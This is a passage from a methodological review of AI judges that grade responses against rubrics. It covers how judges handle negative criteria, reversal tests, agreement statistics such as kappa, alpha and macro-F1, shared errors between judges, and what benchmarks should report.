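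Swapping the meaning of "met" does more damage. A judge that uses "met" to mean "handled well" lowers the example response's score from 0.80 to 0.40. If the response had recommended the pills, the same judge would have answered "not met" and raised the score from 0.40 to 0.80. If the judge swaps the meaning in a share x of cases, the average gap between a clean answer and a faulty one shrinks from 4 points to 4 × (1 − 2x). At 25% the gap is 2 points, and at 50% it disappears.

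A misreading, such as taking the warning about the pills for a recommendation, can produce the same wrong verdict as a swap. The judge's written explanation can help tell the two errors apart, because a judge that swaps the meaning may describe the response correctly and then give the wrong verdict. The two errors also have different remedies. Wu and colleagues address misreadings by telling their judge to distinguish an answer that endorses a claim from one that quotes the claim to reject it.

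Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rubric scores as rewards, once with positive criteria only and once with penalties added. The model scored 66.2 on HealthBench without penalties and 63.2 with them. The researchers suspect that the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria caused the difference, but they did not measure that accuracy in the experiment.

Other explanations are possible, because adding penalties also changed what the model was rewarded for. The normalization could also matter, since the printed reward formula divides by the sum of all weights, including negative ones, and would give the example response 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33. The paper doesn't specify whether the run with penalties used this formula. The result is a good reason to test penalties before training with them, but it doesn't show how often judges get them wrong.

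### Rubrics that contain only penalties

The usual formula fails when a rubric has no positive points, because it would divide by zero. *Autorubric* handles this case separately. The response starts with a score of 1 and loses a share for each fault:

score = 1 − (penalties for the faults present ÷ sum of all penalties)

If a rubric lists faults worth 4, 3 and 3 points and a response commits one of the 3-point faults, its score is 1 − 3 ÷ 10 = 0.7. This scoring method is equivalent to the avoidance form. It suits a safety check that only requires avoiding certain mistakes, but an empty response gets full marks unless the faults include omissions.

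Under this rule, adding a positive criterion can change the score abruptly. Suppose the same rubric gains a 1-point criterion that the response meets. The ordinary formula now applies and gives (1 − 3) ÷ 1 = −2, which *Autorubric* clips to 0. The score drops from 0.7 to 0 even though the response meets the new criterion. The avoidance form would give 8 ÷ 11 = 0.73.

A rubric can also lose its positive criteria during grading. One setting in *Autorubric* removes criteria that the judge marks "cannot assess" before calculating the score. If the judge could assess none of the three positive criteria in the antibiotics example, only the penalty would remain, and the response would score 1 for not recommending the pills. Software that uses this setting should report how much of the rubric the judge assessed.

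### Reversing the response or the criterion

A judge that understands a criterion should change its verdict when the response changes from meeting the criterion to violating it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* on 500 HealthBench conversations with one criterion each. For each conversation, Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, judged each response separately. The table shows the results for the 493 valid pairs.

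| Verdicts on the two responses | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the satisfying response met the criterion | 186 | 37.7% |
| Only the violating response met it | 88 | 17.8% |
| Both met it | 107 | 21.7% |
| Neither met it | 112 | 22.7% |

The judge reversed its verdict correctly in only 37.7% of pairs. A correct reversal requires two correct verdicts, so single verdicts were more accurate. Assuming Mistral-7B's responses satisfied or violated the criteria as intended, the judge marked 59% of the satisfying responses as met and 60% of the violating ones as unmet. A judge that guessed at random would reverse correctly in 25% of pairs, and one that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would do so in 81%. This judge was better than guessing, but too inaccurate to use for grading.

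Some of the failures may come from the responses rather than the judges. HealthBench includes many negative criteria, and an instruction to "satisfy" one is ambiguous in the same way that confuses judges. If the criterion is "Recommends taking the leftover antibiotics", a small model told to satisfy it might write a good answer instead of one that recommends the antibiotics. Even a perfect judge's verdict would then appear to reverse in the wrong direction. The manual inspection should have caught many such cases, but Bagaria and colleagues do not report results separately for positive and negative criteria.

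In their other experiment, they kept the responses the same and had Mistral-7B rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. They sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations with responses from two small models, Gemma and Llama, and again checked the pairs by hand.

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criteria | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not met | 16.8% | 32.2% |
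| Neither met | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Both met | 0.8% | 3.1% |

A response can meet neither of two opposite criteria. For example, "States that antibiotics help with a cold" and "States that antibiotics do not help with a cold" are both false of a response that never mentions antibiotics. For exactly one of the pair to be true in every case, the reversed criterion would have to be "Does not state that antibiotics help with a cold". Bagaria and colleagues count every pair without a reversal as an inconsistency, including pairs where neither criterion is met, which gives rates of 83.2% and 67.8%.

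In nearly all the pairs without a reversal, the judge marked neither criterion as met (the "neither met" row), which may have been right. It marked both as met, a definite contradiction, in only 0.8% and 3.1% of pairs. The true rate of inconsistency could lie anywhere between those figures and the reported ones, depending on how Mistral-7B reversed the criteria. The judge also reversed its verdict almost twice as often for Llama's responses as for Gemma's, so its verdicts must have depended at least partly on the responses.

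The paper lists a temperature of 1.0 for all model queries, a setting that makes a model's output vary from one run to the next. Without a repeated run on unchanged inputs, nobody can tell how many of the judge's verdicts would have changed by chance.

### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the response. They used PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on medical papers. The judge had graded responses from four small models. On the 20% of the data kept for testing, the classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing, depending on which model wrote the responses. Criteria that were longer or had words such as "fails" or "not" were more likely to be judged "not met".

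They conclude that a rubric's wording may influence the judge regardless of the response. A simpler explanation is that responses meet some criteria more often than others. Few responses recommend a double dose of warfarin, so someone who sees only that criterion can confidently predict "not met" and would usually agree with a perfect judge. Words such as "fails" are common in descriptions of faults, so if most responses avoid most faults, those words will predict "not met" even when every verdict is right.

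Physicians' verdicts are also partly predictable from the criterion. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of HealthBench, the criterion alone explained 15.8% of the variance in physicians' labels, which doesn't imply that the physicians ignored the responses. HealthBench also repeats some criteria across many conversations, so an ordinary random split can put the same wording in both the training and test data.

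A better test would compare the judge with human graders on the same responses. If wording biases the judge, its errors, not just its verdicts, should be predictable from the criterion's text. Bagaria and colleagues recognise that differences in difficulty could explain the classifier's success, so they ran the reversal experiments. Those experiments show that the judge is poor, but not that wording is the reason.

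The paper also claims, without evidence, that limited model capacity does not cause the problem. It tested only one judge, with 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues compared judges of different sizes with people on 940 criteria. Kappa was 0.58 for a 7-billion-parameter judge and between 0.74 and 0.80 for judges with 30 billion parameters or more. A larger judge would probably have done better in the reversal experiments too, although nobody appears to have repeated them with a leading 2026 model.

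### Reversing a numerical scale

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on newer judges, using number ratings. They kept the descriptions of quality but reversed the numbers, so that "excellent" was 1 instead of 5. A judge that follows the descriptions should change a rating of 4 to 2. The researchers subtracted each reversed rating from 6 to convert it back, then counted how often the result matched the original rating. They also had each judge rate again on the original scale, to measure how often its ratings changed without the reversal.

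The table gives the results for three of the seven judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries.

| Judge | Same rating when repeated | Same rating after reversal | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |

Reversal lowered agreement below the repeat level in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them. Gemma 4 31B gave almost identical ratings when it repeated the task but was one of the judges most affected by reversal, so a judge that answers one version of a question consistently may still fail to follow a reversed version.

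On SummEval, six of the seven judges were affected least when they rated factual consistency, which they could check against the source article. Ratings of coherence and relevance, which require a more general impression, were affected most. This suggests that specific criteria, such as whether a response recommends leftover pills, may be less affected by a reversal than broad ones. But Kim and colleagues did not test yes-or-no verdicts, so the size of the effect on rubric criteria is unknown.

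Averaging the ratings from both directions brought them closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, though the gains were small. Rubric graders could similarly ask the judge whether a fault is present and, separately, whether it is absent. If the judge answers "yes" to both or "no" to both, a person should check the criterion. This doubles the number of questions for negative criteria, and it won't catch a misreading that affects both answers.

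### Newer tests of negated criteria

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave judges positive and negated versions of the same rules, in both Korean and English, for Korean customer-support conversations. On a negated rule about summarising the conversation at the end, agreement between judges from different providers had a kappa of 0.58 when the rule was in English but −0.05, no better than chance, when it was in Korean. For a rule about referrals, kappa was 0.92 in English and 0.11 in Korean.

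The changed verdicts on the summary rule look like a problem with negation. In 25 combinations of judge and conversation, the verdict changed between the positive and negated Korean versions but not between the English ones. In 23 of those, the negated Korean version got the opposite verdict from the other three versions. But each kappa comes from only 12 conversations, and for seven other rules the differences between the languages were smaller and went in both directions. The study is therefore a reason to test negated criteria in every language a benchmark uses, but it doesn't establish a general error rate.

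Judges respond when a rule changes in a clear direction. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and at least 99% of those changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", the correct direction. Moving an exception within the policy without altering its meaning also changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. A loosened rule is easier to follow than a reversed meaning of "yes", but the result is strong evidence that judges don't generally ignore what a criterion requires.

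Researchers can also mistake their own sign error for a mistake by the judge. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges respond to rewording, originally included a prompt in which "yes" meant that a response contained factual errors, alongside prompts in which "yes" was the good answer. Nearly every judge seemed to change its verdicts at the same rate. The researchers traced this to how the benchmark labelled the answers, and they removed the reversed prompt. They note that removing it probably makes judges look more consistent, because reversed questions are among the hardest.

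Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for positive and negative criteria would answer the question most directly. Correcting a weighted score also requires these figures, but they seem to be rare. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used negative criteria, yet neither group reports them separately. Zhu recommends reporting both kinds of error for every checklist item, which would show any difference between positive and negative criteria.

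A random sample of labels may contain too few faults for this purpose. Suppose people label 200 criteria, 30% of them are negative, and the responses contain a tenth of the faults described. The sample would have about 60 negative criteria but only about 6 faults that the judge should catch. If the judge caught 5 of the 6, its true sensitivity to faults could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. To get a useful estimate, an evaluator has to add responses that contain known faults.

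## Does agreement show that a judge is right?

Benchmarks often publish a single agreement figure, such as LifeSearch's 84.25%, instead of separate error rates for each kind of criterion. How useful that figure is depends on what the judge's scores were compared with.

| Comparison | What high agreement can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The judge with itself | Its verdicts are repeatable | Whether they are right |
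| The judge with other judges | The result depends little on the choice of judge | Whether the judges share mistakes |
| The judge with people | The judge could replace one of those people | Whether the people are right |
| The judge with an independently checked outcome | The verdicts are right, or the score predicts a real result | How the judge does on criteria that nobody can check this way |

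Comparing a judge with itself or with other judges measures reliability, which is how consistently they grade the same case. Validity is how well a grading measures what it is meant to measure, which for a rubric verdict is whether the response satisfies the criterion.

Poor reliability means that some verdicts are wrong, because when two verdicts conflict on a criterion with one true answer, one of them must be wrong. Two judges that disagree on 20% of such criteria therefore have an average error rate of at least 10%. But perfect reliability doesn't show that a judge is right, since a judge that always answers "met" agrees with itself every time.

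### Four ways to measure agreement

Suppose a physician and a judge grade the same 100 criteria. The physician marks 77 as met, the same share as in HealthBench's physician labels.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician: met | 70 | 7 | 77 |
| Physician: not met | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of criteria on which the two give the same answer, here 83%.

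Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance. If the physician and the judge answered at random but kept their overall rates of "met", they would agree on 0.77 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.20 = 66.2% of criteria. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they actually cover:

κ = (0.83 − 0.662) ÷ (1 − 0.662) = 0.50

Krippendorff's alpha compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The 200 labels include 157 "met" and 43 "not met", so two labels drawn at random from them would differ 2 × 157 × 43 ÷ (200 × 199) = 33.9% of the time. The actual disagreement is 17%, so α = 1 − 0.17 ÷ 0.339 = 0.50. Unlike kappa, alpha works with more than two graders, missing labels and ordered ratings.

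Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The first is 2 × 70 ÷ (2 × 70 + 10 + 7) = 0.89, the second is 2 × 13 ÷ (2 × 13 + 7 + 10) = 0.60, and their average is 0.75. Because both scores count equally, a judge can't get a high macro-F1 by always giving the more common answer.

| Statistic | Judge in the example | Judge that always says "met" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 83% | 77% |
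| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Raw agreement barely distinguishes a useful judge from a useless one. Krippendorff's alpha is negative for the useless judge because it pools both graders' labels to estimate chance agreement. This assumes the graders are equally lenient, so a difference in leniency lowers alpha.

Kappa can fall when labels are skewed, even if the judge is equally accurate. A judge that is right on 90% of met criteria and 90% of unmet ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the criteria are met, 0.74 if 77% are met and 0.43 if 95% are met. Kappa falls because chance agreement rises, which leaves less room to improve on chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found high raw agreement alongside kappas near or below zero where one answer dominated, and recommends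 reporting both measures.

Which judge looks best can depend on the statistic used. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, compared five judges from 2025 with HealthBench's physicians while building a medical assistant for midwives in Zanzibar. The table covers cases where the physicians agreed with one another. Its last two columns are calculated from Ren's percentages.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Right on met | Right on unmet | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
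|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron 253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.32 | 0.64 |

GPT-5 ranks last of the five judges on raw agreement, kappa and macro-F1, and its raw agreement is lower than that of a judge that never reads the response. Yet it caught 81.9% of unmet criteria, while Llama 4 Maverick missed more than half of them. On balanced accuracy, which averages the two "right on" columns, GPT-5 ties for first at 76% and Llama 4 Maverick ranks last at 70%. Ren chose GPT-OSS-120B, mainly because its overall rate of "met" was closest to the physicians', but someone screening answers for missing safety warnings might reasonably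 prefer GPT-5.

### The case for trusting judges

The best evidence for AI judges comes from studies in which they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), AI agents look for flaws in design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes, and the criteria come from problems that the projects' maintainers raised. Three models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each judge every criterion three times. Two people also independently grade 28 responses, each making 852 decisions.

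The two people agreed on 89.6% of decisions (κ = 0.75), and a single judge's verdict agreed with a person's on 89.9% (κ = 0.74). If everyone's errors are independent, these similar rates imply that the judge is about as accurate as a person. The judge could be less accurate than that if it makes some of the same mistakes as the people.

The majority verdict of the nine did better still, matching 95.8% of the 763 decisions on which both people agreed. On the 89 where they disagreed, it matched one person 56 times and the other 33 times, and the data don't show who was right. These criteria are also easier to judge than whether medical advice is appropriate, because they name the flaw the agent should have found and a judge mostly has to look for it in the agent's answer.

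HealthBench is a harder test. In a 2025 result cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, its original judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with one another. That is a fairly low standard, because two physicians agree about 78% of the time, hardly more often than a judge that always returns "met" would agree with either of them. Their kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance given how often they answer "met", is only about 0.38, partly because the conversations are missing information.

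Newer judges do not clearly improve on GPT-4.1. The table adds results from *MeditronFO*, from Hisada and colleagues, and from *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), which is the source of the last two rows.

| Judge | Cases | Judge's macro-F1 | Physicians' macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | HealthBench's own check | 0.709 | Similar |
| Gemma 4 31B | All 29,511 physician-graded cases | 0.698 | 0.672 |
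| Judges for the Japanese version, tested in English | 412 cases from 52 conversations | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |
| Majority of five judges, criterion's own wording | 654 cases with a majority label | 0.681 | – |
| The same five judges, official template | 655 cases with a majority label | 0.619 | – |

These figures can't show which judges are better, because the cases, prompts and reference labels all differ. The last two rows show how much the prompt can matter. With the same judges and nearly the same cases, the official HealthBench template lowered macro-F1 by 0.062 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.088), although it asks for an explanation before the verdict. Han and Kim had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

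The reference labels matter just as much. On the Japanese version of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues' main judge scored about 0.85 against labels that a group had settled after discussion. Two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same labels, slightly ahead of the judge, though their scores are somewhat inflated because the labels were developed from their own answers. The judge's score is not comparable with the much lower 0.756 agreement between the two physicians, which was measured on their first answers, before the labels were settled.

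A judge that agrees with experts on one task may not agree with them on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight judges with physicians on five clinical tasks, and none matched the physicians' agreement with one another on all five. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks.

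*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts a judge if the judge's macro-F1 reaches the lower quartile of the human reviewers' scores, or if its 95% interval includes the reviewers' average. The second condition is easier to meet in a small study than in a large one, because fewer cases give a wider interval.

### Making judges agree by rewriting criteria

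When judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. A developer could then find the unclear criteria and fix them without paying for any human labels. Han and Kim tested this idea with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Their procedure had four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into separate clauses. For HealthBench, the 34 criteria that recur across conversations served as the clauses.
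2. The five judges checked every clause on a fifth of the data, and software ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed.
3. The editor rewrote the most contested clauses, up to five for each quality and never more than half. It saw the cases that had divided the judges and the reasons they gave.
4. As a control, the same editor followed the same instructions to rewrite an equal number of randomly chosen clauses from those left over.

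The judges then graded the rest of the data under six versions of the rubrics, including the original and the two rewritten ones. This took 129,770 requests. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests beforehand and used human labels only to evaluate the results. The table shows what changed when the editor rewrote the contested clauses, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | SummEval (news summaries) | HealthBench | Topical-Chat (dialogue) |
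|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha among judges, against the original | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) |
| Alpha among judges, against the control | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |
| Agreement with people, against the original | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646. The control hardly changed alpha, so the gain came from choosing the contested clauses to rewrite, not from rewriting itself. The judges' ratings did not move measurably closer to the experts', though a gain of up to 0.021 in rank correlation, the measure of agreement with people on this dataset, is within the interval.

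The other two datasets showed no effect by the study's standards. The rise on Topical-Chat was less than 0.05, which Han and Kim had set as the smallest change worth counting, and the fall in HealthBench's macro-F1 was not significant after they adjusted for running nine tests. HealthBench was also a weak test of the idea, because the editor changed only 5 of the 34 criteria and these covered 15% of the cases.

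Han and Kim's explanation for SummEval is that the editor can tell that a clause has two readings but can't tell which one the human graders used. In the antibiotics example, judges might split over whether "get checked if you still feel unwell next week" counts as advice to see a doctor if a fever persists. If the editor adds that the response must mention fever, all the judges will mark the criterion as not met. But if the physicians had accepted the looser wording, the judges would now agree on a verdict that the physicians reject.

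On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher (by 0.007 to 0.022) after rewriting the control clauses than after rewriting the contested ones. None of these differences is statistically clear, but they don't support using agreement among judges as the goal when repairing a rubric. The editor and three of the judges are Claude models, so some of the added agreement among judges may reflect how Claude models interpret the clauses.

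Judges can disagree even when a criterion is clearly worded. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs of judges to train models and discarded responses on which their ratings differed too much. Across four runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, this removed about a quarter of 25,600 responses. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the discarded responses. The discarded examples described in the paper had explicit criteria, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini was more lenient. Rewording a criterion that both judges already understand would not fix that difference.

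### Dropping contested criteria

*CalibratedRubric* removes contested criteria instead of rewriting them. For each criterion, it counts the responses on which all judges gave the same verdict and calculates

(1 + number of unanimous responses) ÷ (2 + number of responses)

The strictest setting keeps a criterion only if the result is at least 0.8. With ten responses, this means the judges must all agree on at least nine. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised the kappa between the judges' majority and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743.

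The apparent contradiction with Han and Kim may arise because one method drops contested criteria and the other rewrites them. Suppose a panel's majority is right on 95% of 60 clear criteria and 70% of 40 contested ones, or 85% of all 100. Dropping the contested criteria raises its accuracy to 95% without changing any verdicts. If an editor instead rewrites the contested criteria so that the judges always agree, but the majority is still right on only 70% of them, its overall accuracy stays at 85%.

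The improvement in *CalibratedRubric* therefore applies to the criteria that remain, and coverage is lower. On one set of finance tasks, the same setting kept only 286 of 624 criteria. Like weighting criteria by certainty, shortening the rubric may favour criteria that are easy to judge over those that matter most.

Agreement among the judges also did little to predict which legal criteria they got right. Its correlation with how often the judges agreed with people was only 0.127, so it explained less than 2% of the variation. On the finance tasks the correlation was between 0.55 and 0.6, but a language model produced the reference labels for those tasks. The finance result therefore shows only that the judges tend to agree with another model on the criteria where they agree with one another.

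### Judges that share mistakes

Judges' errors are often correlated, so agreement between judges is weaker evidence that they are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured this correlation on 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels. Its judges included three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and a decision model, Jev, which outputs a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation.

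On all seven sets with ordered ratings, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For ratings of AI assistants' replies, the average kappa was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and the labels. (This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses.)

The researchers then examined Jev's 84 most confident wrong answers. The three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases. If the errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer in other cases with the same criterion and label. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%.

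Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several human raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed with each other. The judges could also have agreed because the prompts left out conventions that the human raters had learned. A developer who relied on unanimous judges would still have been confident in answers that differ from the human labels.

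Judges' shared standards seem to cause more trouble on subjective qualities. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared 42 judges with people on two benchmarks in Indian languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much. Most of this gap disappeared on the one rubric with a verifiable answer. Combining the judges did not help on the subjective rubrics, because it moved the result toward the judges' shared standard rather than the human one.

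### Consistent but wrong

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 AI judges from nine providers choose the better of two answers, collecting about 541,000 judgements. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, scored above 0.95 for self-agreement but strongly favoured answers in a particular position. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a judge without this bias should pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate differed from half by 12.5 percentage points, and Qwen 3 8B's by 19.2.

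Both are small or inexpensive models from 2025, and several stronger judges showed almost no position bias. A rubric judge that sees one response at a time can't have this bias, but it can make a different mistake just as consistently.

Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs that people had labelled as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. Chance agreement alone can't explain a gap that large. If the three labels were equally common, as the paper suggests, 85% raw agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.78, rather than the reported 0.48 or so. The gap probably arises because raw agreement leaves out the ties and kappa includes them.

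In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict every time on repeated HealthBench cases, but it had made a clear mistake before the main experiment, when the researchers tested it on invented cases with obvious answers. One criterion could be met only by a response that did not ask the user for more information, and the response was nothing but a question to the user. Haiku's explanation correctly stated that this fails the criterion, but its verdict was "met". GPT-6 Luna, a judge from a different company, gave the same wrong verdict on its lowest reasoning setting.

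Repeating verdicts is still worthwhile because it is easy and can show that a judge is unreliable. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) collected three verdicts on each of a sample of medical and science criteria, and pairs of verdicts agreed about 95% of the time. When two verdicts on the same criterion disagree, one of them must be wrong, so at least 2.5% of the verdicts were wrong. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend first checking whether a judge's ratings stay consistent after small changes to the prompt, such as typos and synonyms, and then comparing the ratings with people's only for judges that pass.

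### Checking against outcomes

An independently checked outcome avoids relying on anyone's opinion, but it may not be the same as meeting the criteria. On IFEval, a program checks whether each instruction was followed, which tests the judge's verdicts directly. In other cases the outcome is a final result, and the judge's agreement with it also depends on whether the rubric contains the right criteria.

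*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of the second kind. AI agents analysed raw data about where genes are active in tissue, such as tumours, and had to reach a specific scientific conclusion. A program checked each final answer against a conclusion that scientists had reproduced. Separately, four judges used rubrics to score how well each of 792 attempts had handled the key steps.

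The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another, but their average score had a correlation of only 0.24 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.33) with whether the attempt passed. Even in the top tenth of rubric scores, only 34.2% of attempts reached the right conclusion.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because only 47 of the 792 attempts passed, and a rare outcome limits how high the correlation can be. If half had passed, with the same average scores and spread within the passing and failing groups, the correlation would have been about 0.46. A randomly chosen passing attempt outscored a randomly chosen failing one 79% of the time, so the scores did help distinguish the two groups. The rubrics also measured partial progress, so an attempt could deserve a high score and still end with a wrong answer. The judges may have graded the steps accurately, but their agreement could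 not show that a high score meant a correct conclusion.

When no program can check the answer, evaluators can test the judge on outputs they have built to be correct or flawed. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, would require the judge and the rubric to pass such a test before they grade real work. It notes that a poor rubric can cause the same error in grading every answer, making all the grades consistent but wrong. Testing on known cases can expose this problem, although invented flaws may be easier to spot than real ones.

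### What a benchmark should report

A single agreement figure can hide the errors that matter most. In this invented example, a person and a judge grade 700 positive and 300 negative criteria:

| | Positive criteria | Negative criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Met, judge says met | 480 | 12 |
| Met, judge says not met | 40 | 18 |
| Not met, judge says met | 40 | 6 |
| Not met, judge says not met | 140 | 264 |
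| Raw agreement | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 40% |
| Specificity | 78% | 98% |

Overall agreement is 89.6%, and it is higher on the negative criteria, even though the judge misses 18 of the 30 faults. Agreement on these criteria is high because most responses avoid most faults, so "not met" is usually the right answer.

A benchmark should therefore publish the four counts separately for positive and negative criteria, for single and bundled criteria, and for specific and broad criteria. Anyone can use these counts to calculate sensitivity, specificity, kappa and macro-F1, or to correct the average score for the judge's errors. *SoK* likewise recommends counting wrong passes and wrong fails separately.

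Agreement can differ greatly between types of criteria. In Han and Kim's preliminary data, alpha among the judges was 0.76 for a summary's factual consistency and 0.34 for its fluency. *MeditronFO* found that the gap between its own judge's HealthBench scores and OpenAI's depended on the type of criterion, so no single adjustment could make the scores comparable.

A judge's agreement with people should be reported alongside people's agreement with one another, calculated on the same cases with the same statistic. Agreement between people also varies with what is being judged. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians disagreed in 19.2% of cases about expressing uncertainty and 30.0% of cases about seeking context. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* separates cases on which the human raters were unanimous from those on which they split. A judge that disagrees with a unanimous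 label has probably made a mistake, but that isn't necessarily so when the raters themselves disagreed.

The report should also include the exact judge, prompt and reasoning setting, and how often the judge gives the same verdict when rerun on the same input. Changing the judge, prompt or setting requires a new human-labelled sample.
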